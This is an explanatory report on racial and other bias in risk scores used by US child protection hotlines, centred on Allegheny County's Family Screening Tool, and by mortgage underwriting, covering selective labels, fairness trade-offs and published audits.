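# Risk Scores in Child Protection and Mortgage Lending: Documented Bias Cases and What They Show

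## How risk scores are used in child protection and home lending, and how bias in them is measured

A risk score is a number from a statistical model that ranks people by their estimated chance of some event. In the United States, some child protection agencies use risk scores to help decide which families to investigate for abuse or neglect, and most mortgage lenders use them to help decide who gets a home loan. The agencies' scores often estimate the chance that a child will later be placed in foster care, while the lenders' scores estimate the chance that a borrower will default, or fail to repay. Researchers and civil rights groups have argued for about a decade over whether these scores treat people unequally, particularly Black and white people.

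Mortgage applicants ask for a lending decision, whereas child protection agencies screen families because someone reported them to a hotline. An applicant with a bad score is denied a loan or charged a higher interest rate, while a family with a bad score may be investigated.

### From a hotline call to foster care

The child protection process begins with a referral, a report to an agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Anyone can make one, and state laws require some professionals, such as teachers, to report suspected cases. A hotline worker then either screens the referral in, which sends it on for investigation, or screens it out, which closes it. Agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. These figures come from *Child maltreatment 2024: did abuse and neglect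 really decline?* (2026), a post on the blog Child Welfare Monitor that discusses the latest *Child Maltreatment* report from the federal Children's Bureau.

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes how Michigan handles hotline calls, in steps that resemble those in most states. The call lasts about 15 minutes, and screeners send roughly 60% of calls to a local office. An investigator there has 24 hours to begin, 72 hours to meet the child and 30 days to finish. About three quarters of investigations end without enough evidence to substantiate the allegation. In the rest, the investigator judges whether the child is safe at home and, if not, asks a supervisor to petition a court to remove the child to foster care. Supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator. About 3.5% of investigations end in removal, and the average stay in foster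 care is about 17 months.

The Kansas Child Advocate's *How the Child Welfare System Works* notes that an agency may move a child in immediate danger while court proceedings are pending, and that some places assess the needs of low-risk families instead of investigating them.

The small percentages at each step add up over a childhood. Baron and colleagues cite estimates that 37% of American children go through an investigation before they turn 18, including 53% of Black children and 28% of white children. Foster care is rarer but just as uneven. About one in ten Black children enter it at some point, compared with one in twenty white children.

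The best-known scores are used at the screening step. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the hotline worker has the caller's account and hundreds of data elements about the people named in the call, which are hard to use systematically in each case. The county's tool condenses these data into one number, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains. The worker still decides, though county guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is very high. Other tools are used at other stages. In *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a survey for the American Civil Liberties Union, Samant, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) found agencies in at least 11 states using predictive tools. Some rank open cases so that supervisors know which to review first. One scores newborns, and the county offers services to the highest-ranked families.

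### From a credit report to a mortgage

Before a would-be borrower applies for a mortgage, a loan officer or website usually runs a quick prequalification check on the person's credit score, stated income and assets (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2021, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*). The credit score is a risk score that a company such as FICO or VantageScore computes from the person's history of borrowing and repaying. People with low scores may give up after this check, leaving no denial in the records.

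Borrowers who continue submit a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The lender enters the information into an automated underwriting system, software that gives a recommendation on whether the application meets the rules of a particular loan program. The most common one is Desktop Underwriter, from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The software estimates the risk of default with a statistical model, which is the second use of a score in the process. It also applies fixed rules. For loans that go through the software, for instance, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* caps a borrower's monthly debt payments at 50% of income, so a borrower with a low estimated risk of default can still be ineligible.

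A human underwriter makes the final decision. Underwriters reject some applications that the software approved, perhaps because they could not verify the applicant's income or the house appraised for less than expected. They also approve some that the software did not, for example when an applicant can explain a problem in their credit history. Many lenders add their own requirements, called overlays, to the software's.

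Lenders may charge riskier borrowers more when they approve a loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) documents this at an online lender that made personal loans rather than mortgages. The lender aimed for higher returns on loans where it expected to lose more of the principal. A score that overstates a borrower's risk can therefore hurt that borrower even when the loan is approved.

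### How developers build a score

Developers start with past records in which the outcome is known. They choose input variables and a prediction target (the recorded event the model learns to predict), and fit a model that uses the inputs to estimate the chance of the target. Someone then has to pick a threshold above which the score triggers action.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, used a typical set of child protection records. It covered 83,311 referrals to the Allegheny hotline between 2010 and 2014, concerning 47,305 children, and had more than 800 variables for each referral. Their model predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home within 730 days of the call. They took each child's first referral, trained the model on three quarters of these cases and tested it on the rest.

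The threshold for investigating a family is a policy choice. With a lower threshold, the agency finds more of the children at risk but also investigates more families unnecessarily. Thresholds in lending are easier to see from outside. Until November 2025, Fannie Mae required a credit score of at least 620 for loans that went through its Desktop Underwriter software. It then dropped this minimum and relied on the software's analysis of risk factors instead, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score for loans* (2025). The cutoff is now part of a more complicated model, where applicants cannot look it up.

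Risk scores are based on whatever records the institution can get. Child protection tools use records of past contact with the agency, as well as jail, court, juvenile probation, behavioural health, housing and public benefit records. For mortgages, Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists items from the credit report, including late payments, credit card use, foreclosures and debts in collection, along with the borrower's equity in the property, cash reserves, debt-to-income ratio and type of property. Mortgage software may not use race or a proxy for race, meaning a variable such as ZIP code that carries information about race.

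Neither set of records covers everyone evenly. Public agencies keep files on the people who deal with them, so a parent who gets drug treatment through a county program may leave a record that a parent at a private clinic does not. Samant and colleagues add that agencies already investigate Black, Indigenous and poor families disproportionately, so a model that treats past investigations as a warning sign can send investigators back to the same families. Past referrals do carry information, however. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated one. The blog also stresses that much maltreatment is never reported to a hotline, and those children are missing from the data.

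The people missing from lending data are mostly those with thin credit files or non-traditional credit histories. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) names them as the intended beneficiaries of Fannie Mae's 2025 change. People who never apply because they expect a refusal are also missing.

Child protection scores are hard to build around the right prediction target, because agencies care about harm to children but databases record only what officials did. Samant and colleagues compare removal to arrest, since a person can be arrested without having committed a crime and an agency can remove a child who was not maltreated. Substantiation is little better as a target. In fiscal 2024 New Jersey counted 1.2 child victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, and Child Welfare Monitor considers it unlikely that children in Maine suffer more than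 ten times as much abuse and neglect. In mortgage lending, default is a cleaner target because a missed payment means the same thing whoever the borrower is. But it is an imperfect measure of what a loan costs the lender, since government programs absorb much of the credit risk on American mortgages.

### Selective labels

Training records are also incomplete because they show the outcome only for people about whom someone made a particular decision. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' notation, a developer would like to estimate $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the chance of the outcome given a person's recorded information, $X$. The data support only an estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of the outcome given that information among people for whom a human had already made the decision, $D=1$.

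The Allegheny data show whether a child entered foster care only when a hotline worker screened the call in, sending it on for investigation. The model that predicts foster care placement therefore has to extrapolate for the calls that workers dismissed. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked these extrapolations by training a second model to predict the workers' decisions, which are recorded for every call. If the placement model had given high scores to calls that workers almost always dismiss, either the model or the workers would have been wrong. It gave those calls fairly low scores, which is mildly reassuring. But when the researchers altered the data so that workers were always right about the calls they confidently dismissed, the placement model did not generalize to those calls. The workers and the model may also agree in the real data because they share a mistake.

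*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can itself change the chance of a new referral or a placement, so the recorded outcome partly results from the decision the score is meant to inform.

Lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which can leave the default rate among all applicants very uncertain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reports that a German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit (not mortgages) and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. If all 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would have been 1.7%. If none would have, it would have been 61%. Neither extreme is believable, and the bank rejected the people it thought riskiest, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range. Lenders use statistical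 methods known as reject inference to fill in the missing outcomes. The paper argues that these data do not determine what the method it examines corrects for.

Selective labels also distort audits. Measuring fairness only among accepted applicants, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls a naive approach, leaves out the people whom a biased lender wrongly refused.

### Disparity, unwarranted disparity and bias

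A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. Using records that federal law requires lenders to file, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders denied 17% of Black mortgage applicants and 8% of white applicants in 2018 and 2019. The gap shrank to about two percentage points when they compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes relative to the home's value, and with the same software recommendation. The raw gap affects who owns a home, but it does not by itself show that lenders treated equally risky applicants unequally, which is roughly what people mean by a biased decision.

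Adjusting for other variables can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding unfairness. Suppose a lender penalises a trait that is common among Black applicants and unrelated to repayment. If an analyst controls for that trait, the gap will disappear although the lender's policy is unfair. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can also mislead. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that judges risk perfectly and approves everyone below a 10% chance of default. If one group has more members just under that threshold, its approved borrowers will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

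Baron and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by measuring unwarranted disparity, the difference in decisions between people with the same underlying risk. For child protection, they defined risk as whether a child who stays at home would be the subject of a new maltreatment investigation within six months. They computed the gap in decisions between Black and white children separately for those who would and those who would not, then averaged the two gaps, weighting each by how common that kind of case is.

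Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. Michigan's hotline gives each call to the screener who has waited longest, which is close to a random draw. Some screeners' calls almost never end in removal, so later outcomes at home can be observed for nearly all the children in those calls. The researchers relied on the near-random assignment to extrapolate from these screeners' calls to the average risk among all Black and all white children. Only about 2% of calls end in removal, so the share of unobserved outcomes is far smaller than at the German bank.

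Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same risk, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of this gap and investigators for the rest. Nearly all of the gap was among children who faced future risk at home. In that group, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered foster care. Among children without such risk, the gap was small and statistically insignificant. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies may be leaving white children in dangerous homes, which is not how such disparities are usually interpreted.

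A new investigation is an imperfect measure of risk because it depends partly on whom people report. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily for the same conduct, children with the same recorded risk differ in actual risk, and the true disparity is probably larger than the measured one. In a related paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues also found that investigators recorded race differently from how people described themselves for 8–9% of Black and white children, which hid around 24% of the unwarranted disparity in placement.

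In law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. Coots and colleagues summarise how courts had applied disparate impact to lending up to 2025. The plaintiff had to identify a specific practice that produced a statistically significant disparity, and the lender then had to show that the practice was necessary for a legitimate aim, which in effect meant judging creditworthiness. For child protection, Baron and colleagues cite federal guidance from 2016 that applied the disparate impact standard to both screening and investigation. Both accounts predate the legal changes of 2026.

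### Calibration, error rates and why they conflict

Auditors of a score, as opposed to a decision, mostly use three measures. A score is calibrated if people who get the same score have the event at the same rate in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the score flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom it misses. At a hotline, in the terms of *Sibyl* (2021), a false positive is a family without abuse that the agency investigates and a false negative is a real case of abuse that it screens out. (When the target is removal, the match is looser, because a child who stays home and counts as a "false positive" may have suffered maltreatment all the same.)

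Coots and colleagues could not obtain the online lender's own risk score, so they built a model from the same variables, without race or sex. The model was miscalibrated, underestimating the risk of Black borrowers and overestimating that of women. The lender's returns were consistent with these errors. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, less than loans to any other racial group. Adding race and sex to the model would correct the errors but would break fair lending law.

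Simple arithmetic shows that a score usually cannot satisfy all three measures at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with event rates of 20% in A and 10% in B. In both groups, the score catches 60% of events, and 40% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the event | 200 | 100 |
| Events caught | 120 | 60 |
| Events missed | 80 | 40 |
| All flags | 300 | 150 |
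| False flags | 180 | 90 |
| People without the event | 800 | 900 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have the event in both groups, and the score misses the same share of events in each. Yet a person who does not have the event is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The groups' different event rates produce this gap without anyone skewing the score.

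Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Write $p$ for the event rate, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are correct:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The false positive rate can be derived from the correct flags, which make up a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the whole group. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones, or 1.5 in this example. Multiplying the two gives false flags as a share of the group, and dividing that by the share of people without the event, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.225 for group A and 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B, where the first factor is $p/(1-p)$. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR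 but different $p$, their false positive rates must differ.

A developer could make the two groups' false positive rates equal by cutting group A's false flags from 180 to 80, which would lower its rate to 10%. But then 120 of group A's 200 flags would be correct, or 60%, compared with 40% in group B, so a hotline worker would have good reason to take a flag more seriously when the family belongs to group A.

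The table satisfies only what Chouldechova calls predictive parity, meaning that flagged people have the event at the same rate in both groups. Full calibration also requires equal rates among unflagged people, but 80 of 700 have the event in group A and 40 of 850 in group B. Meeting that requirement as well makes the groups' error rates differ more in this example. If 30% of flagged people and 5% of unflagged people have the event in both groups, and the overall event rates stay the same, the score must flag 600 people in group A and 200 in group B. The false positive rates become 52.5% in group A and 15.6% in group B. The false negative rates, which were equal before, become 10% and 40%.

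Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores with any number of levels. They required calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the event, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three requirements can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same event rate, and they can approximately hold only if one of those is approximately true. Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics correctly said that its error rates differed between groups, and defenders correctly said that it was calibrated.

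The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software, so an agency that gave up its score would still face the conflict. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) urge comparing a score with whatever the institution would do without it. At a hotline, the alternative is screeners working from the call and the raw records.

The calculation also doesn't correct for bias in the event rates themselves. If the event is a child's removal from the home, and part of group A's 20% rate is due to officials watching group A more closely, the score can be perfectly calibrated to removals and still overstate the danger to group A's children.

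## Allegheny County: how the score is built and what audits of it found

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child protection hotline since August 2016. It was the first automated model to support decisions in a child protection system, and it is probably the most studied, because the county publishes its methods and has given outside researchers its data. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that Black people make up 13.5% of the county's 1.2 million residents, yet more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan belonged to the team that designed the tool.

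Screeners use the score only for calls that the county can choose whether to investigate, which are mostly about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These calls made up 11,751 of the county's 15,768 referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse as the state defines it, including physical and sexual abuse.

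### What the score predicts and what goes into it

For each child named in a call, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. According to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018), the designers chose to predict removal because it is directly observable, they consider it a good proxy for severe maltreatment, and hotline screeners don't decide it. If screeners controlled the outcome, they could make the model's predictions come true by acting on them. For the same reason, investigators never see the score.

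The county adds that the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. This may overstate the independence. Baron and colleagues found that judges in Michigan rarely disagree with the investigator. Removal also usually follows an investigation, and for these calls the screener decides whether to investigate.

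The model uses a data warehouse that links records from child protection, the county jail, juvenile probation, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and other public services. The second version, for instance, counts the child's referrals over the past 90, 365 and 548 days and the months a parent spent in jail over the past one and three years. It also uses details from birth records, such as whether the mother was married, had a degree or smoked before the pregnancy.

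Race is not an input to the score. The county says adding it would not make the score more accurate, but accepts that other inputs, such as criminal justice history, carry information about race. Up to the end of 2017, 47% of Black children and 39% of white children scored 15 or higher.

The screener sees a score from 1 to 20 rather than a probability. The developers ranked the estimated risks in their test data and divided the ranking into twenty equal parts, so a score of 20 means that a child's estimated risk falls in the top 5% of those older records. When a call concerns several children, the screener sees only the highest score, which makes high scores more likely for larger families. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a $1 - 0.85^3$ = 39% chance that at least one child scores 18 or higher, compared with 15% for an only child. The real effect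 is smaller because siblings share parents and records, but it is still visible in the county's figures below.

### The default rules and the changes of version

In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made the call a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still screen it out. The designers set this threshold to capture as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible.

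The second version replaced this rule with two defaults (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). If the highest score exceeded 17 and any child was 16 or younger, the screener saw "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software set the call to be investigated. A supervisor who disagreed had to give written reasons. About 24% of referrals met these conditions, although only 15% of individual children's records scored that high. If every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, the screener saw a low-risk label and a recommendation to screen out the call. This second default applied to 4% of referrals.

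The county has since widened the low-risk rule. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and families whose children were all at least 7, and the high-risk rule required a child younger than 16 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override both defaults and often do.

The model changed more than the rules did. Version 1 used two logistic regressions. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether the child would be referred again if it did not. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The designers later dropped the re-referral model because custody disputes and similar quarrels can produce many calls without serious maltreatment. Referral is also the step with the largest racial disparity, so a model that predicts future referrals tends to overrepresent Black children.

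Version 2, which took over around the start of December 2018, predicts only removal and uses a method called LASSO. An ordinary logistic regression gives every input a weight and picks the weights that fit past cases best. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, it will fit accidents of the training data. LASSO adds a penalty on the size of the weights, so it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

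where $y_i$ is 1 if child $i$ was removed and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the model's estimated chance of removal, and $\beta_j$ is the weight on input $j$. The first part measures how badly the model fits. The second makes every weight costly, and a larger $\lambda$ drives more of them to exactly zero, which removes those inputs from the model. Out of 451 candidate variables, LASSO kept 126.

The designers compared methods by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the new data, ordinary logistic regression reached 0.64 and LASSO reached 0.76. Two more complicated methods, random forests and XGBoost, did no better than LASSO, and the designers preferred LASSO's plain list of weights, which staff could check for mistakes.

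Version 2 also changed the inputs. The county had left the current allegation out of the score because it thought the model was best at judging long-term risk and screeners could weigh the allegation themselves. It added the allegation when screeners asked, because the change made them trust the score more. The county also added birth records and dropped public benefit records and most behavioural health records, whose formats had changed since the training period.

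Accounts differ on when the county adopted version 3. Rittenhouse and colleagues date it to July 2019, but auditors who received the model's weights from the county in July 2021 understood that an updated version 2 was still in use. The county probably uses version 3 in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues called it the most recent version that year, and the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in use but does not name a version.

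### The designers' own checks

Chouldechova and colleagues found two mistakes in the original evaluation of version 1. The developers had put some siblings from the same call into both the training and test data, which leaked information about test outcomes into training because siblings' outcomes are often alike. They had also used the test cases when choosing the 71 inputs. The reported AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78 was therefore too high. The researchers rebuilt the model without these mistakes and got an AUC of 0.74. The rebuilt model's highest-scoring quarter of cases included 54% of the children who were later removed and 20% of those who were not.

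They then used 14,417 records not used in training to check whether the same score meant the same risk of removal for Black and white children. It did not at the top of the scale, where about 50% of Black children and 30% of white children who scored 20 were later removed. A white child with a score of 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with an 18.

If removals accurately reflect danger, this means that the score was too harsh on white children, the opposite of what most critics feared. But if officials remove Black children more readily than white children who are in equal danger, as Baron and colleagues found in Michigan, a score that measured danger perfectly would produce the same pattern. The designers considered recalibrating the scores within each racial group, which would have raised Black children's scores relative to white children's. If the removals were biased,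 this would have built the bias into the score.

False positive rates also differed between groups. Among children who were never removed, mixed-race children were significantly more likely than others to be flagged at the cutoff for the riskiest quarter. Some imbalance is unavoidable because removal rates differ between the groups. The researchers ran similar checks by poverty status and sex and found no strong sign of bias.

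They propose an "oracle test" to separate complaints about accuracy from other complaints by asking which objections would remain if a tool predicted removal perfectly. Several would, including the worry that removal tracks maltreatment more closely for some groups than for others, which comparing scores with removals cannot settle.

Hospital records can help test the score because an injury does not depend on the agency's opinion of a family. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's referrals to visits to the children's hospital that most local children use. High-risk children had 73% higher odds of a later visit for an injury than other referred children, and 46% higher odds of one for an injury classed as abusive. The high-risk label was a weaker predictor of injury for Black children. It was associated with 23% higher odds of a visit for an abusive injury among Black children,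 compared with 60% higher odds among non-Black children.

The designers included cancer as a placebo, since abuse does not cause it and a good score should not predict it. They saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. Their figures support this for Black children and for all children together. But non-Black children labeled high-risk had 68% higher odds of a cancer visit, a statistically significant difference about as large as the one for abusive injuries. Although cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, some of the link between the score and injuries may reflect other differences between families, such as how often they take a child to hospital.

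### Do public records mark poverty?

Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* that such tools oversample the poor, an objection that *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) discusses. The designers accept this premise, and Chouldechova and colleagues write that poor families typically have more data kept about them simply because they are poor and on welfare.

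The county replied in 2019 that whether using a service raises or lowers the score depends on who used it, what it was, how recently and for how long. It said that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. This rebuts the claim that benefits always count against a family, but it also implies that for the other 55%, benefits were associated with the same score or a higher one.

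Version 2 stopped using the benefit records for technical reasons, not in response to the critics. Poverty still enters the score through other weighted variables, including whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, paid for the child's birth, and several indicators of the poverty rate.

More broadly, the county defends the score by comparing it with the decisions screeners made without it. When the designers scored calls from before the launch, they found that screeners had dismissed one in four of the children whom the model rated riskiest and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to a removal. The ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, whom the county commissioned before the launch, took the same approach and judged the tool ethically appropriate. Later studies of how screeners used the score, including the one by Rittenhouse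 and colleagues, found that racial gaps in investigations narrowed after its introduction. These findings don't show whether the county could have built an equally accurate score that placed less of a burden on poor and Black families.

### The ACLU audit

Marissa Gerchick, Tarak Shah and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined that question in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). The county gave them nearly the same records that the designers had used to train version 2, which covered 2010–2014 and had about 800 variables. It also gave them the weights of several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. They mostly studied the updated version 2, which they call version 2.1, because they lacked the training data for versions 1 and 3.

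Much of the audit concerns the rule that assigns a household the score of its highest-scoring child. In the auditors' hypothetical example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The call is about the 5-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol.

When the auditors gave each child a separate score, Black and non-Black families received all but the lowest and highest scores at similar rates. Under the county's household rule, 33% of Black households were classified as high-risk, compared with 20% of non-Black households. The auditors, like the county, counted a household as Black if anyone on the referral was recorded as Black, so larger households were more likely to count as Black. But Black households scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

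There are reasons to look at every child. The county required this before the tool existed, and its staff have called the choice of which child to label the alleged victim "somewhat arbitrary". Showing only the five-year-old's score could also hide a real risk to the teenager. But the county could show all three scores, which would give the screener more information than a single label.

The household rule also affects the tool's measured performance. The designers tested it child by child, although screeners get one result per household. When the auditors tested it in a way closer to how the county uses it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. A version of the AUC that compares children across racial groups suggested that the score performs significantly worse for Black people.

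The audit's second criticism concerns what the auditors call "ever-in" variables, which record whether a person has ever been in a given system. A parent who was once in the county jail is permanently recorded as such, whatever the charge and even without a conviction. By contrast, Pennsylvania requires agencies to expunge old maltreatment reports, which the model can then no longer use. For unfounded reports, this happens after as little as a year and 120 days.

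| Share of households in the 2010–2014 referrals | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| High-risk under the county's rule | 33% | 20% |

A call that names more people is more likely to receive the mark, because one person's history is enough to trigger it. Among referrals with at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of non-Black households.

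The auditors then retrained the model without the variables they objected to. The full model had an AUC of 0.739. Removing either the juvenile probation data or the ever-in variables lowered it to 0.737, and removing both along with the behavioural health data lowered it by less than 0.01 in total. In discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, and the retrained models are plausible candidates.

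When the probation data was dropped, the share of families with a probation history who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. Dropping the ever-in variables shrank the racial gap among large referrals only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, or by about a tenth. The model can probably recover much of the same information from related inputs, such as recent months in jail. Dropping the ever-in variables could still matter a good deal to a parent who stays out of trouble, because recent months in jail eventually drop out of the count and the parent's score would then fall.

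Two models with similar AUCs could still flag different families at scores of 18 and above, where the county mainly acts, because the AUC measures ranking over the whole scale. But the burden of proof seems to lie with the county, which has not shown that the contested variables help at those scores. The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time they published. The county's 2024 review of research on the tool does not list the audit in its references.

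The auditors argue that choices such as the household rule are policy decisions that the designers treated as technical ones, but they decline to say whether the tool is fair. The figures support their argument, because the same underlying model produces much more similar results for Black and non-Black families under one way of displaying the scores than under another.

### Disabled parents and the Justice Department

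Some of the contested variables concern disability. Version 2.1 used three variables from behavioural health records: whether the child had any such history, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how many days had passed since a parent last used these services. The auditors compared people in the data whose inputs were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's history, and those with the history scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points can raise a family's score from 15, where the screener has full discretion, to 18, where the default is to investigate. Versions 1 and 3 use diagnoses of particular disorders, some of which count as disabilities under American law.

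The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool over its treatment of disabled people. According to the version of the story on WESA (2023), a local radio station, Pittsburgh family lawyer Robin Frank had filed a complaint with the department the previous October for a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. In another case, reported in Youth Today, officials removed the Hackneys' baby after she arrived at a hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. The parents and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities, but this is unconfirmed. The score could have influenced only the decision to investigate, not the removal.

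The county said it had not heard from the Justice Department. It defended its use of disability data by saying that they help predict removal (Fortune, 2023). This is a weak defence for version 2.1, since the audit found that the model ranked children almost as well without them. Diagnoses might improve predictions more in version 3, which the auditors could not test in the same way. Even if they do, the reason could be that officials are quicker to remove children from disabled parents.

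The department has found that Arizona's child protection agency discriminated against parents with disabilities. In one case, the agency delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because of general concerns about her disabilities, rather than specific things she did. A weight on behavioural health history is also a generalisation about a group, but the Arizona finding concerned caseworkers' assumptions and does not settle how the law treats a statistical model.

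The outcome of the Allegheny inquiry is unclear. The Associated Press later credited its own reporting with prompting a civil rights investigation, but neither the county's 2024 research review nor its web page on the tool mentions one.

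## Allegheny County: what happened when screeners used the score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that following the Allegheny tool's score alone would have produced a much wider gap between Black and white children than hotline workers produced by combining it with their own judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps shrank after the county gave its workers the score. Both findings can be true because the first study compared workers who had the score with the score alone, while the second compared them with workers who had no score.

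### Workers with the score and the score alone

Cheng and colleagues imagined a policy, which the county has never used, of investigating every child who scored 15 or higher and nobody else. They applied it to calls from August 2016 to May 2018, when version 1 was in use, and left out calls where the workers had no choice about whether to investigate.

Shortly before Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues presented their paper, the county told them that their data misidentified some children and sent them a corrected set. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022), they repeated every calculation with the corrected data.

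| Share of children sent to investigation | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, same calls | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

In the original data, the gap was 9 points for workers with the score and 20 points for the score alone, so the correction did not change the main result.

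The result depends somewhat on the cutoff. In the original analysis, a cutoff of 15 produced the second-widest gap of any from 10 to 20. The researchers chose 15 because the county's software labelled scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. The second reason is weaker in the corrected data, where the policy would have sent 59% of these Black and white children to investigation and the workers sent 47%. But a much stricter policy, investigating only the children the tool marked as mandatory screen-ins, would also have produced a wider gap than the workers did. The tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children this way, a gap of 11.7 points.

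Both shares in the bottom row are well above the county's own figures for scores of 15 or higher (47% and 39%). Cheng and colleagues used recomputed scores because a software fault had distorted many of the scores workers saw, and this may explain part of the difference. Version 1 included the re-referral model that the county later dropped, so the 17.9-point gap may not apply to later versions.

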